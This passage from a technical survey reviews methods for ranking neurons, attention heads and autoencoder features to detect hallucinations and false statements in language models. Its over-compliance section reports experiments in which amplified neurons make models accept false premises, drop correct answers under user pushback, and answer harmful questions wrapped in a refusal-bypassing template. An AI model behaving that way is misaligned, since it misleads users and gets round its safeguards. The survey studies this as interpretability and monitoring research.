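Autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, so they can also be scored by their *difference in firing frequency*. If $f_j^{\,T}$ and $f_j^{\,F}$ are the shares of true and false statements on which feature $j$ is above zero, the score is $f_j^{\,T} - f_j^{\,F}$. It is high for a feature that is active on one class and not the other, however weak the activation. Ferrando and colleagues call this a separation score and use it to compare names a model can recall facts about with names it can't. They computed it separately for basketball players, films, songs and cities, and ranked each feature by its worst result of the four, so that a feature specific to films couldn't rank first. They also dropped features that were active on more than 2% of ordinary text. Both precautions would work equally well for truth, with topics in place of types of name. The score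 misses features that are active on both classes but more strongly on one, so Ferrando and colleagues switched to the t-statistic when they compared right answers with wrong ones.

All these rules treat each feature as if the others didn't exist. An *L1-penalised regression* scores all of them together. With $y_s = +1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, it finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

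$$\sum_{s}\log\big(1 + e^{-y_s (w \cdot a(s) + b)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| ,$$

and the score of feature $j$ is $|w_j|$. The first term penalises wrong verdicts. The second makes every nonzero weight costly, so most weights end up at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues define their hallucination neurons as those with nonzero weights, although they apply the regression to CETT, a measure of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, and not to the activations themselves.

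A feature gets a large weight here if it adds information that the other features lack. If two features are near copies, one may take all the weight and the other none, so a weight of zero doesn't mean a feature is unrelated to truth. Ranking features by these weights can therefore give very different results from scoring each feature separately. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used both L1 weights and single-feature AUROC to select coordinates that distinguish AI-written text from human text. The two selections had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.05 to 0.19. For four of the six text generators, the L1 selection was 4 to 13 times smaller and worked at least as well. The AUROC selection was better for one of the other two.

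Minimal pairs make one more score possible. For $P$ pairs of a true statement $s_p$ and its false partner $s'_p$, the *mean absolute change* is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big|a_j(s_p) - a_j(s'_p)\big| .$$

$C_j$ differs from the difference in means, $\Delta_j$, only in taking the absolute value of each pair's change, so a rise in one pair can't cancel a fall in another. A neuron that responds to France changes a lot between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", and just as much in the other direction between "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". It therefore scores highly on $C_j$ and close to zero on $\Delta_j$.

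An attention head's activation is a vector, so most of these rules need an extra step. A researcher can subtract the head's average vector on false statements from its average on true ones, project every activation onto that direction, and score the projections. The statements used for scoring should differ from those used to find the direction, because even a direction fitted to random labels partly separates the statements it was fitted on. The paired rule needs no direction. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a head's output changes when a prompt gains or loses one fact, by averaging $\lVert h(x_1) - h(x_0) \rVert^2$ over pairs of otherwise identical prompts.

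### A worked ranking

The *truth score* is the difference in means, $\Delta_j$, and the *fact-sensitivity score* is the mean absolute change over minimal pairs, $C_j$. These are working names for comparing the signed and unsigned rules, and no paper appears to define a score under either one. Li and colleagues' attribution difference is the closest to a truth score, but it compares a neuron's estimated contributions to the right and wrong answers instead of its activations. *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026) defines a "sensitivity score" on 15 pairs of correct and slightly incorrect inputs, but it gives one number for each layer rather than one for each feature.

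Suppose three features have these activations on four statements:

| Statement | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true (Paris is in France) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Affirmative, false (Paris is in Italy) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Negated, true (Paris is not in Italy) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Negated, false (Paris is not in France) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| **Truth score, affirmative only** | 1.5 | **2.0** | 0 |
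| **Truth score, all four** | **1.4** | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Fact-sensitivity score** | 1.4 | **1.9** | 0 |

On the affirmative statements alone, B ranks first. On all four statements, A averages 1.95 for true statements and 0.55 for false ones, so its truth score is 1.4. B averages 1.25 and 1.15, so its score falls to 0.1. C has the highest activations but responds only to "not", so it scores zero.

B ranks first again by fact sensitivity. Its activation changes by 2.0 in the affirmative pair and 1.8 in the negated pair, for an average of 1.9, while A's average is 1.4. B responds to whether the city and the country match, which the edit always changes.

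Suppose a detector calls a statement true when the activation is above 1.2. It gets all four statements right with A, but gets both negated ones wrong with B. A linear probe on B and C also fails, even though C indicates which statements contain "not". If we plot the four statements with B on one axis and C on the other, the line segment joining the two true ones crosses the segment joining the two false ones, so no straight line can separate true from false.

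Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same pattern in whole activation vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The method takes the difference vector for each minimal pair and finds the direction along which those differences are largest. Like fact sensitivity, it ignores sign, so swapping the labels within a pair doesn't change the direction. When the pairs included both affirmative and negated statements, the resulting direction was almost identical to the matching direction (cosine similarity 0.96) and not very similar to the general truth direction (0.16).

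Fact sensitivity is therefore a poor rule for choosing a detector's features. It is more useful in a preliminary search, for dropping features that hardly change when a statement becomes false. The remaining features can then be chosen by their truth scores, computed over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

### The layer and the token

A dense probe usually reads one layer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, which covers eleven models, the best layer was the last one in the three GPT-2 models and between 46% and 75% of the way through the larger ones. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared layers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of right and wrong answers. Average AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle one and 0.918 at the last. Averaging the verdicts of probes on five good layers gave 0.954.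 The middle layer is a reasonable default, and searching for the best one adds about 0.01 AUROC. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing layers by Cohen's $d$, but this picked scattered layers and did worse than choosing them by the probes' accuracy on held-out training data.

Ranking all the features in a model doesn't require this choice, but it compares activations whose typical size differs between layers. Subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts the activations on one scale. Blicharz and Grunwald do this before fitting the L1 regression, because a feature with small activations would otherwise need a large weight, which the L1 penalty discourages.

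To choose which token to read, Marks and Tegmark looked for the places where an activation affects the model's judgement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second version with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had a strong effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They chose to read the activation at the full stop, in layer 15.

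The full stop also helps because the last word differs between the two members of a pair, so an activation read at that word partly reflects which word it is. Vicidomini compared both choices in six models. Without the full stop, the average AUROC was already 0.534 at the embeddings, before the model had done any computation. With the full stop, it was exactly 0.5, the expected chance level.

When the model is answering a question, the researcher can read the features at the last token of the prompt or at a token of the answer. Using the last prompt token allows a warning before the model has written anything. For a property spread over a longer passage, Gurnee and colleagues suggest taking each neuron's mean or maximum over the passage, but note that this makes the neuron's role harder to determine. The detector should read the same position that the ranking used.

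### How many features, and with what weights

A detector can use a single feature. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2B that separate right answers from wrong ones, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73 on test data. It was most active on text about things unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it probably detects uncertainty more than falsehood.

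With several features, the detector adds up their standardised activations $z_j(s)$, each multiplied by a weight:

$$V(s) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, z_j(s),$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features. It calls the statement true if $V(s)$ is above a threshold. The number of features is best chosen by trying several values on data that played no part in the ranking, and stopping when more features no longer help. Lee and colleagues found that 200 of the roughly 4,000 coordinates in a layer gave 98.3% of the AUROC of the whole layer.

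Each feature's weight can be its truth score or just the sign of that score, $+1$ or $-1$. Gurnee and colleagues instead fit a new logistic regression to the selected neurons, whichever rule selected them. This corrects for overlap between features. If five of ten selected features are near copies, equal weights count the same evidence five times.

A fitted regression also has drawbacks. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a model encodes truth along one direction and some unrelated property along another that partly overlaps with it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated property, because that separates the training statements by a wider margin. The result may classify well without pointing along the truth direction. The difference in means, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, doesn't have this problem if the unrelated property is balanced between the two classes. For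 new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct it with the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary together:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For other kinds of statement they leave out $\Sigma^{-1}$.

They tested both sets of weights by adding each direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measuring how far its answers moved towards TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. When the directions came from statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores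 were 0.58 and 0.55.

It is less clear how much accuracy the simple subtraction loses. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that comparing an activation's distances to the average correct and the average incorrect activation scores within 0.02 of a trained probe. Lee and colleagues found that projecting onto the difference in means gave an AUROC of 0.834, far below the 0.952 of a regularised logistic regression. These results are closer than they seem, because *The Confidence Manifold* first uses the labels to reduce each activation to between two and eight dimensions, while Lee and colleagues use the raw activations. Without the reduction, the difference in means scored only 0.72 to 0.91 in *The Confidence Manifold* as well. Lee and colleagues closed about 73% of the gap between their two scores by accounting for how the coordinates vary together.

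The amount of labelled data matters too. With 400 labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, the distance rule in *The Confidence Manifold* had an AUROC of 0.907, and logistic regression had 0.894. Adding dimensions lowered the AUROC for GPT-2 from 0.758 with three to 0.621 with 32, because the same examples had to determine more weights. With a handful of features and a few hundred statements, simple weights are likely to reduce performance only slightly.

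### Separate data for selecting, fitting and testing

When a ranking covers many features, the top one can score well by chance. Suppose we score the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B on 100 statements, half of them true, and none of the neurons has anything to do with truth. Their AUROCs would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the neurons were independent, the highest AUROC would be roughly 0.75. On new statements, that neuron's AUROC would fall back to about 0.5.

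Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, selected autoencoder features from Gemma 3 4B that distinguish paradoxes, contradictions and coherent statements, and displayed their activity on the same 85 prompts used to select them. One feature was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on no other prompts. But a feature active on three random prompts out of the 85 would have a 5% chance of being active only on paradoxes, and the autoencoder has 16,384 features. Lee therefore calls the selected features candidates.

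The usual remedy is to divide the statements into three parts. The researcher ranks the features and fits the weights on the first, chooses the layer, the number of features and the threshold on the second, and measures performance once on the third. Ferrando and colleagues use 50%, 10% and 40% of their data. A more careful version ranks the features and fits the weights on separate statements. The selected features perform better on the statements used to rank them than on new ones, so weights fitted on those same statements will be too large. When data are scarce, cross-validation repeats the whole procedure with a different part held back each time. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) uses a simpler split, choosing the layer and the measure on a random half of the names and testing on the other half.

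Related statements have to stay in the same part of the data. If "Paris is in France" is in the training data and "Paris is in Italy" is in the test data, the detector has already been trained on the topic and most of the wording. Vicidomini therefore never splits such a pair, and *The Confidence Manifold* keeps all answers to a question together.

Shuffling the labels is a good check on the entire procedure. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within each of 45 pairs, then repeated every step, including the search for the best layer. Even with these meaningless labels, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588, and in one run out of twenty it was above 0.664. These figures are a better baseline than 0.5 for judging the 0.938 from the real labels.

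### The threshold, and what happens when falsehoods are rare

The detector labels a statement true if its score $V(s)$ is above a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more false statements but also flags more true ones. Some researchers set it so that half the statements are labeled true, as Marks and Tegmark did when they asked the model directly for its verdict. That works on a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements, but in most real uses false statements are much rarer.

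Suppose 200 of 10,000 statements are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false statements and 20% of the true ones. It flags 160 false statements and 1,960 true ones, so only 7.5% of its 2,120 flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements, 80% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of statements is false, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the false statements and $q$ of the true ones, the share of alarms that are right is

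$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)} .$$

If 2% of statements are false ($\pi = 0.02$) and the detector catches 80% of them ($r = 0.8$), half its alarms are right only when the share of true statements it flags, $q$, is as low as about 1.6%. Because true statements are so numerous, $q$ matters far more than $r$. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common false statements are. Accuracy doesn't help either, since a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

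A detector whose flags are right 7.5% of the time can still be useful. A person who checks the 2,120 flagged statements will find 160 of the 200 false ones after reading about a fifth of the material. Blocking every flagged statement would be much harder to justify, because it would remove 1,960 true statements. A paper that recommends a detector for filtering answers should therefore report how many true statements the detector flags at the chosen threshold, along with the expected share of false statements.

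### What a reported accuracy has to beat

Researchers should compare the ranked features with random ones, because if the signal is spread widely, almost any group of features will detect it. Lee and colleagues found that 100 coordinates chosen at random had an AUROC of 0.840, which is about three quarters of the way from guessing to the 0.952 of their full probe. On such data, a random selection would achieve most of what a ranked one does. Gao and colleagues compare their neurons with random ones for this reason. The researcher should draw many random sets, each with the same number of features from the same layers as the ranked set. Residual-stream coordinates may do better at random than MLP neurons, so each kind of feature needs its own comparison.

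A dense probe trained on the same statements shows how much information the feature selection loses. The comparison is fair only if the probe is properly regularised. On chat models, Lee and colleagues raised a logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957 just by strengthening the penalty on its weights. A ranked detector that scores slightly lower than the dense probe may still be preferable if someone wants to inspect its features or switch them off.

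*The model's confidence.* This baseline needs no access to activations, and researchers compute it in several ways:

- The probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) restricts this to the tokens that state the answer itself, and also tries the lowest probability among them.
- P(True), for which the researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the reply "True".
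- Verbalised confidence, a figure that the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Semantic entropy. The researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. It is zero if all the answers agree.

Semantic entropy requires the most computation. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, the model had to generate five answers and a second model had to group them, while a detector based on activations needed a single pass.

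Whether activations beat confidence depends on the questions, and apparently on who wrote the answers. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a large advantage for activations on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA but none on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, P(True) scores from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the analysis, and the probe scores well above even the higher figure.

The detectors in *The Confidence Manifold* read answers supplied by the dataset. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues instead had seven models write their own answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability of the answer predicted errors better than a dense probe did. In the two smaller models, the probe did slightly better, but neither method worked well. The probes might have done better with more data, since the 500 questions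 had to cover both training and testing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also finds no advantage in using activations on multiple-choice questions.

| Answers | Source | AUROC from output | AUROC from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied, misconceptions (Qwen2-7B) | *The Confidence Manifold* | 0.48–0.64 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Supplied, ordinary questions (Qwen2-7B) | *The Confidence Manifold* | 0.93–0.95 | 0.91–0.97 |
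| The model's own, trivia (Qwen2.5-7B) | Roy and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The model's own, trivia (Pythia-6.9B) | Roy and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Multiple choice | *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Lee and colleagues warn that a detector built from supplied answers may not work on the model's own. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. The difference-in-means direction from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is no better than guessing.

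The probability of the answer is the first baseline to try for a detector of the model's own mistakes, because it takes almost no extra computation. The selected features may still contain information that the probability lacks. To check, a researcher can fit one regression on the probability alone and another on the probability and the features together, then compare the two on the test set. Activations also have a practical advantage, because a detector that reads them at the last token of the prompt can give a warning before the model has written any of its answer.

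## Accuracy reported for neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features

Gao and colleagues selected their hallucination neurons using answers the models wrote themselves. This avoided the risk that a detector built on supplied answers would fail on answers the model wrote. They studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

### How Gao and colleagues select neurons

For each TriviaQA question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model at a temperature of 1, which makes the wording vary between runs. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times while still giving an answer. They dropped questions with mixed results because a single wrong answer may be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that state the fact, such as a person's name, and left out filler like "The answer is".

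The method doesn't use a neuron's activation directly. A neuron can have a high activation and still do little, because the second matrix of the MLP may multiply it by small weights. The CETT measure therefore compares what the neuron adds to its layer's output with the output as a whole. Let $z_{j,t}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, $w_j$ the column of the second matrix that belongs to the neuron, and $h_t$ the MLP's output. Then

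$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert} .$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a column of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 20, has a CETT of 0.05.

Gao and colleagues describe this ratio as the fraction of the information at a token that comes from the neuron. That description is loose, because the values in a layer add up to at least 1, and often to much more, since the neurons' contributions are vectors that partly cancel. CETT also ignores sign, so activations of 2 and −2 give the same value. And a neuron's CETT rises if the layer's output vector gets shorter, even if the neuron's activation stays the same.

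For each response, the method averages every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. An L1-penalised regression then learns to recognise the answer tokens of wrong responses. Its negative examples are the answer tokens of right responses and the filler from both kinds. Including the filler discourages the regression from choosing neurons that are active throughout a wrong response and have no particular connection with the answer. (The formula printed in the paper gives right answers the label 1, which contradicts the text. Anyone who reimplements the method should follow the text.)

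The strength of the L1 penalty determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's score on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The TriviaQA score falls if the selection includes neurons the model needs. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues kept 0.10 neurons per thousand, or about 35 of the 348,160. Cavus and colleagues kept nine when they later repeated the experiment on that model.

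### Accuracy on four sets of questions

For testing, each model gave one sampled answer per question, and the classifier used only the answer tokens. Gao and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. They used new TriviaQA questions, Natural Questions (also general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical) and a set of questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". The table gives the accuracy of the hallucination neurons in per cent, with the accuracy of the same number of random neurons in brackets.

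| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
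| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On TriviaQA, the hallucination neurons are 14 to 20 points more accurate than random ones. Their average accuracy over the six models falls from 79% on TriviaQA to 69% on Natural Questions, although both datasets cover general knowledge. Accuracy falls most in the two largest models, by about 15 points each, and ends up lower than in the smallest model. Random neurons also lose about 5 points, so some of the fall is unrelated to how the neurons were selected.

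The results on invented things vary far more. Gao and colleagues write that hallucination neurons did better than random ones in every model and setting, but in Llama 3.1 8B the hallucination neurons scored 43.1% on this set and random neurons scored 50.6%. The scores above 90% may not show that the neurons track truth. No answer about a medicine that doesn't exist can be right, so the replies that count as faithful are presumably those that decline to answer. A classifier could tell these from confident inventions by wording alone, which may be why random neurons in Mistral 7B score 80.9%.

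Random neurons are also a weak baseline, since beating them doesn't show that the selected neurons beat a dense probe or the probability of the answer. The probability is the more important comparison on TriviaQA, where it beat a dense probe in most of the models Roy and colleagues tested. A practical drawback of the neurons is that a second model has to find the answer tokens before the classifier can read them, so the classifier can't give a warning before the answer is generated.

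Neurons can also detect harmful text without labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did not beat trained classifiers.

### Over-compliance

Gao and colleagues suspected that their neurons reflect what they call over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they seem to want. On this view, inventing an answer is much the same behavior as accepting a false premise. They tested this by multiplying each positively weighted neuron's activation by a factor $\alpha$ between 0, which switches the neuron off, and 3. Any single neuron contributes so little to its layer's output that its CETT grows almost in proportion to $\alpha$.

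They then measured how often the model complied in four situations:

- The question has a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
- The prompt contains a passage with a false claim, for example about Marie Curie. The model complies if it answers according to the passage.
- The user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it changes to a wrong answer.
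- The user asks one of 390 harmful questions, inside a template designed to get past the model's refusals. The model complies if GPT-4o judges the reply harmful.

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ in all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 adds about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger. The rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of correct answers abandoned under pressure rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues think strong amplification may push the model's activations outside their normal range.

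A model with tripled neurons might accept more false premises simply because it works less well. Scaling the same number of random neurons would have tested this, but the paper compares each model only with itself at other values of $\alpha$. Damage is a less likely explanation for the results with $\alpha$ below 1, because there the model became better at resisting. The second situation may not be a fault, since many people who paste a passage into a prompt want an answer based on it, whether or not it is accurate.

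In their last experiment, Gao and colleagues investigated where the neurons come from by applying the classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. The old threshold no longer suits the base model's activations, so they report AUROC instead of accuracy. It was well above the 0.5 expected by chance for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 80% at the best threshold corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. The Mistral neurons therefore seem to work almost as well in the base models as in the instruction-trained ones.

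The hallucination neurons' own weights also changed less than those of most neurons during instruction training. Gao and colleagues ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least), so the average rank was 0.5. Hallucination neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small, but in some of the Gemma and Llama models the average may have been little more than 0.58. The AUROC results are better evidence than these ranks that the neurons predate instruction training.

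If the neurons originate in the base model, they are hard to explain as compliance, because a base model has not been trained to please a user. Gao and colleagues reply that ordinary training on text rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model learns to supply an answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A simpler reading of all three experiments is that the neurons are active when the model produces an answer without support for it. That would make them useful for detecting guesses, but it gives no reason to expect them to detect misconceptions, which a model repeats with confidence.

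### Ranked heads against random heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced the usual way of ranking attention heads. They fitted a linear probe to the output of each head, ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples, and shifted the activations of the top heads in a direction associated with truth while the model generated its answer. Researchers still use the ranking, without the intervention, to build detectors.

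Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, build on it. Their detector reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In every layer, they fit a logistic regression to each head and keep the head with the highest AUROC on the training data. The detector's score is the plain average over the $m$ layers,

$$\bar L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l ,$$

where $L_l$ is the score from the chosen head in layer $l$, on the scale of log-odds.

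They then replaced each chosen head with a random head from the same layer, and repeated this fifty times. Across the nine combinations of three models and three sets of labelled statements, the average AUROC fell by at most 0.007. That largest fall, from 0.954 to 0.947, was in Llama 2 7B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Choosing the worst head in every layer lowered the AUROC to 0.917 in that case, and by between 0.005 and 0.021 in the other eight. Averaging the five best heads in each layer instead of using one raised the AUROC by at most 0.001.

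The ranking makes little difference here because the heads carry largely the same information. Within a layer, the predictions of two heads' probes had an average correlation of 0.65 or more in each of the three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 28 heads of a layer carried about as much information as 3.5 independent heads. Averaging over layers also hides differences between heads, since a poor head in one layer has little effect on the average. A detector that used only one head in the whole model would probably gain more from the ranking.

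This result can't be compared directly with the 14 to 20 points that separate Gao and colleagues' neurons from random ones, because the two random baselines are too different. The comparison therefore doesn't show that truth is concentrated in a few neurons but spread over many heads. In Gemma 3 4B, 35 random neurons give a classifier 35 numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one random head from each of the 32 layers gives 32 probes 128 numbers each, or about 4,000 in all. Even neurons with no special role might do well if thousands of them were used, as Lee and colleagues' random coordinates did.

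Guo and colleagues also asked whether the layers deserve different weights. For a vector of weights $w$, they measured the separation between the classes by

$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w} ,$$

where $d$ holds the difference between the average scores of false and true statements in each layer, and $\Sigma$ records how the layers' scores vary together within a class. The weights $\Sigma^{-1}d$ make $J$ as large as possible. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, these weights gave an average AUROC of 0.896. The plain average gave 0.897 and the best single layer 0.875. Reading all the layers helped, then, but fitting the weights didn't.

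The fitted weights come close to the plain average because the layers' mean already contains most of what distinguishes one layer from another. Fitting them also requires estimating $\Sigma$, which has 528 different entries for a model with 32 layers. When Guo and colleagues estimated these entries from a sixteenth of the training data, the fitted detector scored between 0.002 and 0.092 below the plain average. Regularising the estimate removed most of that gap.

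The detector's performance depends mainly on the input text. The table compares its average AUROC over six models with that of Guo and colleagues' baseline, a probe in the style of *Inference-Time Intervention*.

| Test | HalluTracer | Earlier head probe |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's statements | 0.976 | 0.971 |
| HELM (supplied statements) | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| HaluEval2 (supplied statements) | 0.833 | 0.819 |
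| TruthfulQA (the model's own answers) | 0.758 | 0.672 |

On the short statements built from tables, both methods are close to perfect, so the choice between them makes no difference. For TruthfulQA, the model wrote its own answers and GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, judged whether they contained a factual error. The detector is much weaker there, although it makes its prediction before the model writes the answer. It had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of 24 cases, but the comparison leaves out the probability of the answer. Guo and colleagues ruled out statement length as a simple alternative explanation, since a classifier given only the length of each supplied statement never exceeded an AUROC of 0.555.

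In five models, Guo and colleagues also fitted their probes to the whole residual stream at each layer and averaged the scores in the same way. Compared with using one head per layer, the AUROC changed by at most 0.005 on two of the sets of statements and rose by about 0.02 on HELM. Choosing one head per layer therefore performs almost as well as using the whole residual stream, but no better.

### Heads inherited within a model family

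A ranking would be more useful if it carried over to other models. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, looked for this in models that share an ancestor. They also score each head by the accuracy of a linear probe, but their labels are about a different kind of truth. The prompt contains a passage or an image, a question and an answer, and the probe has to tell whether the answer is faithful to what the prompt supplied. A head could rank first on this test and have no connection with what the model learned in training. (Choi and colleagues call the probe's accuracy a "Truth Score", which is not the difference in means that the term stands for here.)

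Choi and colleagues compared Vicuna 7B, a chat model, with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which other developers made from it by adding image input. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B with two of its descendants. Within a family, the attention heads' accuracies correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When they used text for the ancestor or the descendants and images for the other, the correlations in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Correlations with Mistral 7B, an unrelated model, were 0.04 to 0.08.

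The correlations within families are good evidence that later training doesn't change most heads' roles. Choi and colleagues support this by measuring how much the heads' weights differed, which was about 0.03 on average within the family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Despite the near-zero correlation with Mistral, that model could still have just as many heads of this kind in other positions, because heads have no natural order. There is no reason to expect the fifth head in layer 12 of one model to match the fifth head in layer 12 of another model trained from scratch.

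Choi and colleagues also report that 80% of the top twenty heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31, which they take as a sign that such heads belong to the middle and later layers. But those layers make up 22 of the model's 32, so on average about 69% of randomly chosen heads would be there too.

To use the ranking, they multiply each head's output by a factor that grows with its score,

$$g = 1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{norm}(S),$$

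where $S$ is the head's probe accuracy and $\lambda$ sets the strength. They call this TruthProbe. On HaluEval, where a model has to say whether an answer is factual or hallucinated, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.7% to 35.0%. Vicuna went from 38.9% to 38.5% with its own scores and to 48.5% with scores taken from its ancestor, Llama 2 7B. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of answer, all these figures are below chance, so TruthProbe made bad judges less bad.

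The image results are more convincing. With scores from Vicuna, the base model, the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. Vicuna's scores generally worked about as well as the image model's own. A ranking of one model's heads may therefore be reusable in models derived from it, at least for faithfulness to a given text or picture.

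### Autoencoder features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues computed their separation scores on names from Wikidata. To label the names, they had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counts as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it gets every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. They acknowledge that some labels will still be wrong, because a correct completion can be a guess.

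In Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separate known from unknown names appear from around layer 9 onwards. The top feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features work across players, films, cities and songs, which was the purpose of ranking features by their worst result. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and those for known names were active less often.

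These features affect what the chat model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the direction of the unknown-name feature to the residual stream, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the direction for known names made refusals slightly less common. In one example, the model gave a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player the researchers had made up. The added vectors were large, about twice as long as the residual stream, but the researchers also added random features at the same strength as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

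A feature for unknown names is at best an indirect detector of false statements. "Paris is in Italy" contains two well-known names, so it should not activate such a feature. The feature could help detect answers that a model fabricates because it lacks information, and hallucination neurons also seem likely to work in those cases.

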